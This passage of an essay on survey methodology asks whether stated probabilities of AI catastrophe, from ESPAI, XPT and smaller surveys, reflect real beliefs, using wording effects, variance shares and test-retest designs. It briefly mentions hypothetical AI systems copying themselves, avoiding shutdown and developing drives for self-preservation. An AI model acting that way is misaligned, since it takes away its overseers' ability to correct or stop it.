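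In one experiment, researchers asked whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. Fewer people said yes if they had just answered a question about abortion when the baby is likely to have a serious defect. In 1979, changing the order shifted answers by 10 percentage points among people who were very certain of their views and, as expected, by more (28 points) among people who found the issue difficult. In three repetitions, however, the two groups shifted by similar amounts (15 and 18 points, 8 and 12, and 25 and 22), and Krosnick and Schuman attributed the 1979 difference to chance.

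In another experiment, more people said they would not "allow" public speeches against democracy than said they would "forbid" them, although the two answers mean the same thing. The gap was 17 points among people who were very certain and 19 among those who were not. In a repeat of the experiment that asked about strength of feeling, the gap was 22 points among people with strong feelings and zero among the rest, the opposite of what the theory requires.

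The table gives the average results for each kind of change. A positive number means the change had more effect on people with weak attitudes, as the usual assumption implies.

| What changed | Experiments | Extra effect on weak attitudes, in percentage points | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the answer options | 4 | +2.8 | No |
| Order of the questions | 5 | +2.8 | No |
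| Tone ("forbid" or "not allow") | 2 | −10.0 | No |
| Adding a counterargument | 9 | −2.8 | No |
| Agreeing with a statement or choosing between two | 4 | −5.4 | No |
| Offering a middle option | 3 | +17.2 | Yes |
| All experiments | 27 | −0.4 | No |

Only adding a middle option had the expected effect. When a question about penalties for using marijuana offered "about the same as they are now", the share of people choosing a middle answer rose by 23 points among those with weak feelings and by 10 among those with strong feelings. But people with weak feelings also tend to have moderate views, so many of them may have chosen the middle option because it described their view better than the two extremes. Someone who chooses it for that reason has an opinion that the question without a middle option doesn't let them give.

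Krosnick and Schuman argue that people can judge how strong their own attitudes are, because questions that ask about this do identify people who are hard to persuade and whose opinions last. If so, an opinion can be stable over time and still sensitive to wording, so a wording effect is not evidence that the opinion is unstable.

Lavine, Huff and colleagues (1998), in *The Moderating Influence of Attitude Strength on the Susceptibility to Context Effects*, argue that attitude strength does matter for the influence of neighbouring questions. They measured strength in several ways, three weeks before testing that influence. A later survey that used the television scales found that the time people took to answer predicted the size of the scale effect much better than how certain they said they were. Response time may therefore be a better indicator of the state of people's opinions than their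 own descriptions.

None of these experiments asked for a probability, and how well a person resists a wording change may depend on the type of change. Practice with small numbers will help someone convert 0.02% into odds, but a strong conviction about AI will not. Familiarity with the arguments might make someone less susceptible to a question that mentions loss of control, but not to a misleading set of answer options. Krosnick and Schuman's experiments give little support to the Forecasting Research Institute employee's claim that experts would be less affected because they already had views.

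### Noise and shift in stated probabilities

Two kinds of error can distort a stated probability. Random error, or noise, varies between people and occasions, so it spreads the answers out. Systematic error, or shift, pushes everyone who sees a particular question in the same direction, so it moves the average answer.

Suppose three researchers answer 1%, 5% and 20% when asked for percentages. A month later, asked for odds, they say 1 in 10,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500. The change in format has made every answer, and therefore the median, a hundred times smaller. But the ratios between the researchers' answers are the same as before, so it would be odd to say that they had no views.

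Now suppose that the same three people answer in percentages both times, and their second answers are 5%, 20% and 1%. The median is 5% both times, so a report of the survey would describe expert opinion as unchanged. Yet nobody gave the same answer twice, and a person's first answer didn't help predict their second. We therefore can't tell whether people have firm beliefs just by checking whether the median moved.

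Studies of answer formats are more useful when they check for both kinds of error. In the Dutch survey of health risks, clicking on a line instead of typing changed how many people answered 50%, but the answers remained informative in every format. The Scottish avalanche study found that the average answer differed between percentages and frequencies, but a lower average doesn't show whether the people who gave the highest percentages also gave the highest frequencies.

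The same gap affects the survey of college graduates. A shared shift would explain why the ratio between their median estimates for AI and for all causes barely changed, but that ratio can also stay the same when individuals change rank. Since the same sample answered in both formats, the Institute could compare each person's two answers to see whether the people most worried when answering in percentages were also the most worried when answering in odds.

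Such a comparison must allow for noise, because even two answers in the same format won't match perfectly. If two formats measure the same belief with independent errors, the correlation between them should equal the square root of the product of their test-retest reliabilities. For example, if people's percentages and odds each correlate at 0.6 with their own answers in the same format a month later, the percentages should correlate with the odds at √(0.6 × 0.6), or 0.6. A correlation near 0.6 would mean that people use the same underlying view to answer both formats, however far apart the medians are. A correlation of 0.1 would mean that people answer each format fairly consistently but on a different basis, like the gambler who kept choosing one bet and kept putting a higher price on the other. These correlations are best calculated from the logarithms of the probabilities, so that a shift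 by a constant factor has no effect and a few very high answers don't dominate.

### How much a wording effect can diagnose

A wording effect is evidence of missing beliefs only if people without a belief are more likely to show it than people with one. Suppose half of a group of researchers have a belief about AI catastrophe, and a change of wording would move the answers of 60% of them and 90% of the others. It would then move 75% of the group, and learning that a researcher's answer moved would raise the chance that she had no belief from 50% to only 60%. If the wording moved both kinds of people equally often, as Krosnick and Schuman's results suggest for strong and weak attitudes, learning that her answer moved would not raise the chance at all.

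Even this small inference requires knowing whose answers the wording changed, and a split-sample experiment such as ESPAI's can't show that. The loss-of-control wording may have raised many people's answers a little or a few people's answers a lot.

The size of a wording effect tells us more about whether people have a belief than the fact that an effect exists. If people have lasting considerations that point in different directions, a change in wording could easily move their median answer from 5% to 10%, but not lower it by a factor of 600,000. Either the college graduates had no firm view about how likely AI is to destroy humanity, or they had one that at least one of the formats kept most of them from expressing.

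## Are wording effects small next to the differences between people?

People who believe the disagreement about AI catastrophe is real claim that changes in wording move answers much less than answers to the same wording differ from person to person. ESPAI does not test this claim, but it reports enough figures on the three extinction questions to allow a simple calculation.

### Wording's share of the variation in ESPAI

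The calculation needs the size of each group, its mean answer and its standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean. Grace and colleagues report these figures:

| Version | Respondents | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 points |
| Loss of control | 661 | 19.4% | 26 points |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 points |

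The version a person read accounts for about 0.6% of the variance (the standard deviation squared) in the answers. The mean of all 2,637 answers is 16.6%, and the means for the three versions are 0.4 points below it, 2.8 above it and 2.2 below it. Squaring these differences and averaging them, weighted by group size, gives a variance between versions of about 3.2. Averaging the three squared standard deviations with the same weights gives a variance within versions of about 557. The total variance is the sum of these two, so the share between versions is 3.2/(3.2 + 557). If wording had no effect, chance would still produce a share of about 0.08%.

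Squaring differences makes small effects look even smaller. Without squaring, the typical distance between versions is about 1.8 percentage points, about 8% of the 23.6 points between people. The means of the general and loss-of-control versions differ by 3.2 points, or about 0.13 standard deviations. Two people picked at random from the general group would differ by about 32 points (the square root of the average squared difference), ten times the gap between those means.

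So the claim is right about these three questions if percentage points are the right unit. But the 0.6% comes from three similar sentences that people answered in the same format, so it doesn't show how much effect a bigger change would have. Variance also gives very high answers a lot of weight. In the general group, one person who wrote 90% adds as much variance as 43 people who wrote 5%, and changing those 43 answers to 0.005% would hardly affect the result.

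### Larger effects on timing

Format matters much more in ESPAI's timing questions, which asked some people for the probability by fixed years and others for the year matching fixed probabilities. Adamczewski compares the raw answers about when AI could do the job of a retail salesperson. Among people given fixed years, the median answer was a 50% chance by 2043. Among people given fixed probabilities, about 85% put their 50% date at 2043 or earlier. The median person in the fixed-years group would therefore have been more cautious than about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group. The gap was wider for later dates. The fixed-years group's median answer for 2073 was 90%, but well over 85% of the fixed-probabilities group put their 90% date before then.

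If each group's answers formed a bell curve, the distance from the median to the 85th percentile would be about one standard deviation, roughly eight times the distance between the general and loss-of-control versions. In two groups of equal size, the format would then account for about a fifth of the variance. The other four-fifths would be differences among people who answered the same question in the same format. For 2043, the middle half of respondents gave answers from 30% to 90%.

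The effect was slightly smaller on the main timing question, which was about machines outperforming people at every task. People asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years, while people asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median answer of 50%. The second wording therefore doubled the time to a 50% chance. The curves that AI Impacts fitted can't have caused this, because these are the numbers people typed. But 40 years was not an unusual answer even among people asked for a date, since their 85th-percentile answer was 50 years.

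### Percentage points and factors

How large a wording effect looks depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The largest known one in surveys about AI, the college graduates' drop from 2% to 1 in 30 million, is a fall of only 2 points but by a factor of 600,000. The means of two ESPAI versions are further apart in points, at 3.2, but differ by a factor of only 1.2.

On a base-10 logarithmic scale, each one-unit step multiplies the probability by ten, so the distance from 0.001% to 0.01% is the same as the distance from 1% to 10%. Adamczewski gives the example of two forecasts, 1% and 10%. Replacing the 1% with 0.1% lowers their ordinary mean only from 5.5% to 5.05%, but it lowers the geometric mean of the odds, which averages on a logarithmic scale, from about 3.2% to 1.0%.

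Which scale is better depends on what the comparison is for. Percentage points measure differences in expected harm, because a rise from 1% to 2% adds as many expected deaths as a rise from 20% to 21%. A logarithmic scale is better for measuring how much evidence separates two estimates. Moving someone from one in a million to 1% takes evidence about 10,000 times as likely to appear if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, whereas moving someone from 20% to 21% takes almost none. Two people who say one in a million and 1% are only a percentage point apart, but their views are very different, and anyone arguing about whether people really disagree should take that into account.

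The XPT forecasters were very far apart on a logarithmic scale. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted their forecasts of extinction caused by AI by 2100 into annual risks. Excluding forecasts of exactly zero, the 95th-percentile annual risk was 489,000 times the 5th-percentile one. Over the whole period, his figures correspond to about one in a million at the 5th percentile, 1% at the median and 37% at the 95th.

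The graduates' median therefore changed by a larger factor than the one separating almost the least worried XPT forecasters from almost the most worried. The two groups are different people, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale, but an effect of that size is not small next to the differences between people.

A rough calculation shows how large an effect would have to be among forecasters to matter this much. Suppose that half of the XPT participants had answered in a format that made every estimate smaller by the same factor. If their forecasts formed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, Grilo's percentiles would imply a standard deviation of about 1.7 powers of ten, and the format would account for the following shares of the variance:

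| Factor by which the format lowers estimates | Share of the variance due to format |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 100 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 43% |
| 600,000 | 74% |

These shares are approximate because the forecasts were lopsided, with a long tail of tiny numbers. But an effect 6,000 times weaker than the graduates' would still explain about a quarter of the variation.

ESPAI's extinction questions are near the top of the table. The interquartile range for the general version was 19 points, and because people favour round numbers, the two quartiles were probably 1% and 20%. The middle half of the answers would then cover a factor of 20, while the medians of the general and loss-of-control versions differ by a factor of two. Wording would be a minor influence either way, accounting for about 2% of the variance in answers to those two versions on a logarithmic scale (again assuming a bell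 curve), compared with 0.4% in percentage points.

Logarithms distort the comparison too, because they magnify differences between very small numbers. A forecaster who writes one in ten million and another who writes one in ten billion may both mean that it won't happen, yet a log scale puts them as far apart as 0.1% and 100%. Zero has no logarithm. Seven of the 163 forecasts that Grilo examined were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters, and he supposes that these people meant an astronomically low risk. An analyst can replace each zero with a tiny number, but Adamczewski rejects a similar fix for the ESPAI timing data as a headline method, because the choice of number is subjective and massively affects the result. Some of the enormous spread in XPT may therefore come from different ways of writing "negligible". The graduates' fall to 1 in 30 million may likewise exaggerate how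 far their opinion moved.

### Two populations with the same results

All of these comparisons measure wording effects against the whole spread of answers. To show that the disagreement is real, we would have to measure them against the part of the spread that persists when the same people are asked again. ESPAI's split-sample experiment can't isolate that part because each person answered only one version of the question, once.

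Suppose there are two populations of 2,637 researchers. In the first, everybody has a firm belief about the probability of AI catastrophe and reports it accurately, apart from a small effect of the wording. In the second, nobody has any belief, and each person who receives a question answers by drawing a numbered ticket from a box. Each of the three versions of the question has its own box, which holds exactly the answers that the believers gave to that version.

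Surveys of the two populations would produce the same means, medians and standard deviations, apart from chance differences. Wording would account for about 0.6% of the variance in both. The other 99.4% would come from sincere disagreement in one population and entirely from the tickets in the other.

A second survey a year later would distinguish the believers from the ticket-drawers, but only if the researchers could match each person's two answers, because the published results for each population would hardly change. A believer who wrote 60% the first time would write 60% again, while a ticket-drawer who wrote 60% would be no more likely than anyone else to write a high number the next time. The correlation between the two years' answers would therefore be 1 among the believers and 0 among the ticket-drawers.

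The 2022 and 2023 editions of ESPAI produced very similar results. The medians of the general and loss-of-control versions stayed the same, and their means moved by only 0.5 and 1.1 points. Grace and colleagues call the similarity of answers across questions, surveys and groups of researchers robust evidence that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk. It is good evidence that a new sample would give similar answers, but a new sample of the ticket-drawers would also give answers similar to the first.

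A researcher who builds an answer from whatever comes to mind that day would behave much like someone drawing tickets, if chance mostly decided what came to mind. Real respondents could also give a mixture of answers, some that last and some that don't.

One ESPAI result is evidence against the idea that everyone just draws a ticket from the same box. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America. With a single shared box, where they had studied would make no difference. But each region could have its own box, filled with the numbers that people there usually hear. Specialists and superforecasters could also have separate boxes, which would fit Karger and colleagues' finding that the gap between the two groups in XPT persisted through four months of argument. Two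 groups can keep differing even if the answers of the people in them vary a good deal at random.

### Person, wording and occasion

Statisticians deal with this problem by treating each answer as a sum of several parts:

answer = overall average + person + wording + person-by-wording + occasion

The person part is how far someone's answers lie above or below the average across all versions and occasions. The wording part is how much a version raises or lowers everyone's answers. The person-by-wording part is any additional effect a version has on a particular person's answers. For example, a researcher who thinks that loss of control is the only serious danger would react differently to the loss-of-control version than one who worries mainly about terrorists with obedient AI systems. The occasion part is the difference between a person's answers to the same version at different times, which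 could come from her mood, the week's news or a typing error.

If the sources of variation in people's answers are uncorrelated, their variances add up. In ESPAI, the wording variance is about 3.2. The other 557 combines differences between people, differences in how people respond to the wording, and changes from one occasion to another. We can't tell from the published table how much comes from each.

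The 0.6% counts only shifts in the group's mean, so it leaves out part of wording's effect. If the loss-of-control version raised half of the answers by ten points and lowered the other half by ten, the mean would not move and wording's share would be zero. The standard deviations suggest a less extreme pattern, in which the wording probably raised high answers by more points than low ones. Adding 3.2 points to every answer would have moved the mean from 16.2% to 19.4% and left the standard deviation at 23. Raising every answer by a fifth would have moved the mean by the same amount but increased the standard deviation to about 27.6. The actual figure was 26, and the 2022 survey had a similar gap, of 22.1 against 26.2. On a logarithmic scale, an increase of a fifth is the same for everybody, so some of what looks like a personal reaction in percentage points may be a shared one.

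Taken literally, the real-disagreement claim could hold even if little of the variance of 557 lasted. If 90% of it were noise that vanished by the next survey, the remaining 56 would still be 17 times the variance due to wording. Wording effects would then be small next to stable differences between people, as the claim says, even though most of the apparent disagreement was noise. Reading the spread of answers as disagreement therefore requires a further premise, that most of the spread lasts, which small wording effects don't establish.

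Different survey designs can separate different parts:

| Design | What it measures separately | What stays mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Different people answer different versions, once each | Wording | Person, person-by-wording and occasion |
| The same people answer one version twice | Occasion | Person and person-by-wording |
| The same people answer two versions once each, in random order | Wording and person | Person-by-wording and occasion |
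| The same people answer both versions at least twice | All four | Nothing |

Suppose people's answers correlate at 0.6 when they see the same version twice and at 0.5 when they see one version and then the other. The 0.5 comes from what carries over between versions, so the person part makes up 50% of the variance within a version. The extra 0.1 comes from reactions to a particular version that recur each time people see it, so the person-by-wording part makes up 10%. The remaining 40% comes from the occasion. The sittings need to be far enough apart that people don't just remember their earlier answers.

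Studies with most of these features exist for ordinary forecasting questions. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate in five surveys. In one format, participants divided 100% among ranges of values. In the other, they received fixed probabilities and named a value for each, much like the ESPAI respondents who had to name a date. Everyone answered two sets of six questions in the first survey and the same two sets in the last, with the formats swapped. They answered three other sets in between.

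Zhu and colleagues report how consistently each format identified accurate forecasters. Between the first and last surveys, people's accuracy scores correlated at 0.58 when they named values for fixed probabilities, but at only 0.26 when they gave probabilities for ranges. The format can therefore affect how noisy the measurements are as well as how high the answers are. Part of the gap between the correlations seems to come from the scoring, because in the researchers' simulations the scores for probabilities clustered together whenever the outcome was unsurprising. Forecasts of extinction have no accuracy scores, so an AI survey using this design would have to correlate people's answers across surveys instead.

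AI Impacts could begin to test this with data it already has. ESPAI respondents answered both the five-outcome question and one of the extinction versions, but Grace and colleagues do not report how closely each person's two answers agreed. A low correlation would count against reading the differences between people as real disagreement, but a high one would be less informative because people who have just written a number tend to stay near it.

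### The same people, asked two questions

A small survey from 2021 does show pairs of answers. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, the first because of too little technical research on AI safety and the second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The mean answers were about 30% for the first and 40% for the second, and the medians were 20% and 30%.

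Bensinger published 19 people's pairs of answers alongside their comments, and the two answers correlate at about 0.72. The average rises by 14 percentage points between the questions, but answers to the research question alone range from 1.9% to 98%. In the equation's terms, the person part would be about 72% of the variance within each question, and the person-by-wording and occasion parts would make up the rest.

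That figure probably overstates how much people really disagree. They answered both questions in one survey, so someone who made up 50% for one could easily write something similar for the other, and the calculation would count this as a difference between people. The 19 were also self-selected, since they had chosen to work on AI risk, to answer the survey, and to explain their answers. Bensinger noticed that people with high estimates were more likely to leave substantive comments.

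The comments show that a large gap between one person's answers can have a reason behind it. Someone who answered 20% and 50% thought work on how AI is deployed was very important but did not count it as technical research. Someone who answered 20% and 90% thought technical research was necessary but that humanity would also need a far broader effort. An analyst with only the numbers might have attributed both gaps to noise. Other comments suggest that some answers were not firm. One person who wrote 56% for unintended behaviour said a literal reading of the question would lower it to about 38%, and many people described their numbers as uncertain or unstable, or said they might change with more thought.

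Answers also varied with where people worked. The five respondents who named MIRI as their employer had a mean answer of 80% for unintended behaviour, compared with about 28% among those who named another organisation. This 52-point gap is five times the difference between the two questions' means. Its exact size is unreliable because the MIRI group had only five people, and colleagues may hold similar views because they hear each other's estimates.

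Wording effects are hard to isolate by comparing separate surveys because the people usually change along with the question. Around the same time as Bensinger's survey, another group of researchers asked people at several of the same organisations for the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI, meaning one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Their question also counted catastrophes from deliberate misuse, which should have raised the answers, but the median was 10%, compared with 30% for Bensinger's question about unintended behaviour. Their respondents chose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal. But only one of the 43 who gave an affiliation worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey, so the list and the difference in respondents are both plausible explanations for the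 lower median.

An even larger gap has the same problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from the audience at a Harvard University event, on a question adapted from the ESPAI version to which AI researchers gave a mean answer of 16.2%. The audience had chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years after the researchers, so we can't attribute the whole 34-point gap to differences between people.

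## Do people's answers last, fit their other views and predict anything?

ESPAI can't show how much of the spread in its answers would remain if the same people answered again, but other studies come closer to testing this. Some followed people through an argument about AI risk, others compared their estimates with their wider opinions, and a few checked old forecasts against what happened.

If people really disagree about the probability of AI catastrophe, someone who gives a high probability now should still give a high one in a few months, and her other views about AI should help explain it. Someone who picks a number at random would fail both tests. But someone could pass them by working out a number on the spot from a lasting attitude, such as distrust of technology companies, so the tests are better at ruling out random answers than at establishing a belief about catastrophe itself.

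### Debates that changed few minds

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that four months of argument in the XPT changed few minds, even among the most active participants. That suggests participants had some view to defend.

It is weaker evidence that the numbers were stable. Participants revised forecasts they had already recorded, so a forecast left unchanged looked consistent even if the participant had never reconsidered it. Some participants also found the debate limited. In the comments under the Institute's announcement, one said they often waited more than a week for teammates' feedback and by then had forgotten almost everything except their own notes. Another wasn't sure they had ever changed their mind in a comment thread. According to a third commenter, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, so those who stayed may have held firmer views than those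 who left.

The Forecasting Research Institute then organised a smaller and more intensive debate, which it describes in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024). For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, 22 people who disagreed strongly read background material, argued online and by video call, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. Eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and the other 11 were concerned specialists whom the Institute had found through the effective altruism movement and the project's funder, Open Philanthropy.

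The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only about 7% on a logarithmic scale, because the higher median was 250 times the lower one at the start and 167 times at the end.

Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the remaining gap. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned participants 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Some of the changes in estimates had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. People whose estimates rest on reasons should behave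 this way, keeping their estimates when they find the opposing arguments weak and revising them when relevant circumstances change.

But people can also keep a number because they remember it or have defended it in front of others. These participants knew which camp they were in, and one remarked on being "technically" among the sceptics despite feeling concerned about risk. The Institute also asked which future events would most change people's estimates, and one of the most informative for both groups was whether their own peers changed their minds. The Institute thinks people would mostly treat such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence, though it doesn't rule out simple deference.

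Scientists who certainly have theories are also slow to give them up. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that after researchers on opposite sides of a dispute ran studies together, about 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. The failure to converge on AI risk is therefore normal for people with considered views. But scientists also have reputations to protect, so the comparison can't show whether people keep their views out of conviction or pride.

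Neither debate could show whether people would give the same number again without remembering it, because the participants had spent weeks discussing those numbers.

### Who changes their answer after a talk?

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 61% of the 89 people who completed both surveys chose the same range for the probability of catastrophe before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. The paper was written by the event's two speakers, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

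That figure is weak evidence about lasting belief. Only about an hour separated the two surveys, so everyone could remember their first answer, and some ranges were 20 percentage points wide, so changes within them would not show. The direction of the changes is more useful, since 29 people moved up and 6 moved down. If people had picked ranges at random each time, about as many would have moved down as up.

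The changes also depended on how much people had already heard or read about the subject. One person who had heard nothing is missing from the table below.

| Previous exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
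| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Before the talk, people's exposure to the arguments had no significant relationship with their estimates. The newcomers and the well-read gave similar answers but held them with very different firmness, and surveying them only once would not have revealed that difference.

Both readings can explain this pattern. A newcomer who had no probability in mind might have invented one before the talk and a higher one after an hour of hearing about extinction. But a newcomer with a real, weakly supported belief should also change her estimate more than an expert, who had probably heard the arguments before. Some people may also have felt that a higher answer was expected of them after the talk. A follow-up a few months later would help tell these explanations apart, since estimates raised by new reasons should fall back less than estimates raised by the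 mood in the room.

### Do the estimates fit people's other views?

XPT participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks, and the Forecasting Research Institute describes the correlation across subjects as high. Random answers would not correlate. Someone who thinks that governments handle emergencies badly has a reason to worry about all three dangers. But the correlation would also appear if some people tended to give larger percentages whatever the question.

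Another XPT result counts against that second explanation. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones. A habit of writing large numbers should have affected both. These participants also overestimated the long-range AI risk that others would forecast. This suggests that they projected their own view onto others, though people could also project a number they had just made up.

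Agreement about the near future also makes it hard to trace the disagreement to specific expectations. If worried people were worried because they expected faster progress over the next few years, their short-range forecasts should have been unusual too. In the eight-week debate, the Institute measured how much the gap between participants would shrink, on average, once the answer to a short-run question became known. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the answer would reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

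Calculations of this kind use conditional probabilities, which could also provide a strict test of whether a person's answers fit together. The Institute gives the example of someone with a 25% estimate who thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. She would lower her estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. Someone who made up each number on a different day would be unlikely to produce consistent figures, but someone who gave them all in one sitting could have done the arithmetic first.

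The two groups' longer-range views fit their estimates well. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. A sceptic who expects humans to stay in charge for another four centuries has good reason to put the chance of catastrophe before 2100 very low.

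The concerned group's median probability for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. So the sceptics' 0.12% does not mean they think AI is harmless. One of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Much of the dispute is about how fast events will unfold and how hard it would be to kill everyone, so a survey that covered only the period up to 2100 would make the two groups seem further apart on the dangers of AI than they are.

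This is the best evidence that the disagreement has some content. The groups' answers differ where they expect different futures and agree elsewhere. However, participants had eight weeks to develop those expectations, so they may have formed some of them to support a number they started with. The groups also differed in what they counted as evidence. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, while concerned participants started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans on most continents. Someone can hold such an outlook for life without attaching a probability to it.

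In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for similar differences among 111 people with a background in machine learning. Most were academic researchers, and about 9% worked on AI safety. They rated how much they agreed with nine statements and how familiar they were with several technical terms. Field identified two clusters of opinion. People in the first saw future AI systems as tools that humans could always turn off, and tended to think others overstated the catastrophic risks. People in the second expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

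Respondents who were familiar with ideas from AI safety tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Most respondents (63%) had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with this research. But concern could equally lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its risks.

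The links are also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with agreement that people overstate the risks, so one accounts for about 5% of the variance in the other. Field's diagram of the clusters includes any significant correlation of 0.25 or more, which is a low threshold for identifying two distinct world views. Across the sample, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. A person can consistently think a danger is exaggerated but still worth attention, so a division into two camps describes many researchers poorly.

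Field also gave each person one of four short texts, including a vivid warning about the near future and a news article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that any text had an effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, so modest effects would have been hard to detect. Around 10% of those contacted took part, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that supported the study. The main limitation is that the survey measured agreement with statements, not stated probabilities. It supports the idea that experts have lasting attitudes about AI, but people with those attitudes could still have to make up a percentage when asked for one.

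### Researchers who had hardly thought about it

ESPAI asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who chose "very little" (e.g. "I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" (e.g. "It has come up in conversation a few times") gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as the full sample.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace uses this result to answer the objection that worried researchers were more likely to take part and so raised the median. Her argument answers that objection, because the median stays at 5% without all the researchers who had thought at least moderately about the subject.

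The same result counts against the view that the 5% was a belief people already held. People who can't remember thinking about smarter-than-human machines probably hadn't already estimated the chance that such machines would destroy humanity. The option "a lot" came with the example "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic", so respondents who chose a lower option had passed over the description for people with their own views. Half of those who chose the two lowest options still gave at least 5%.

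Their 5% may be a default, like the 50% that some people write to mean "I don't know". Or perhaps these respondents quickly worked out a new estimate from what most AI researchers already know, such as how fast the technology is improving and how rarely new technologies turn out as badly as people fear.

The spread of the answers could help separate these explanations. If 5% is a default, people who had hardly thought about the subject should cluster more tightly around it than people who had thought about it a lot. If people drew on their own background knowledge, the answers of those who had hardly thought about the subject should be at least as scattered as the others', because people with little information can go wrong in many directions. AI Impacts could compare the two groups using data it already has. It would learn more by asking some of the respondents again, because at Harvard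 the newcomers' estimates resembled everyone else's until the talk began.

People who had thought more about AI gave similar or higher estimates, but this doesn't show how thinking affects an estimate either, because people who concluded that AI was safe may have lost interest and stopped thinking about it. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people as they learned more.

### Can rough numbers predict anything?

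Accuracy is only an indirect test of belief, but if people's estimates regularly track what happens, they must contain information that random answers would not.

People's estimates of their own chances of survival are informative, although many are crude. In the Health and Retirement Study, most people round their estimates to multiples of five or more. But Michael Hurd and Kathleen McGarry found in 2002 that participants who survived to a later interview had put their chances of a long life about 50% higher than those who died. People also revised their estimates when they developed a new illness. Few of them can have had an exact probability in mind before they were asked, but they knew about their health, and their answers reflected it.

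This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that a number means nothing because it was rounded or took effort to produce. It does not apply directly to AI catastrophe, because people have private knowledge of their own bodies and have watched relatives grow old, while an AI researcher has no comparable information about the end of humanity.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured how much information the finer details of a forecast contain. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people in the Good Judgment Project, a tournament on world politics that ran from 2011 to 2015. One of its 380 questions was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. About three-quarters of the forecasts were multiples of 5%.

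The team scored each forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. They then divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal ranges, moved every forecast to the middle of its range and scored it again. If the finer differences between forecasts had been arbitrary, this rounding should not have increased the error. The table shows the average increase.

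| Forecasters | Two ranges | Three ranges | Seven ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| All forecasters | 31.4% | 11.8% | 1.9% |
| Superforecasters | 562% | 236% | 40.4% |

The superforecasters' losses look very large partly because their original errors were so small. If someone gives a 1% chance to an event that doesn't happen, her squared error is 0.0001. The lowest of seven ranges runs from 0% to about 14%, so rounding to the midpoint turns her forecast into 7% and makes the error about 50 times larger. On the median question, rounding to seven ranges raised superforecasters' error by 10.2%.

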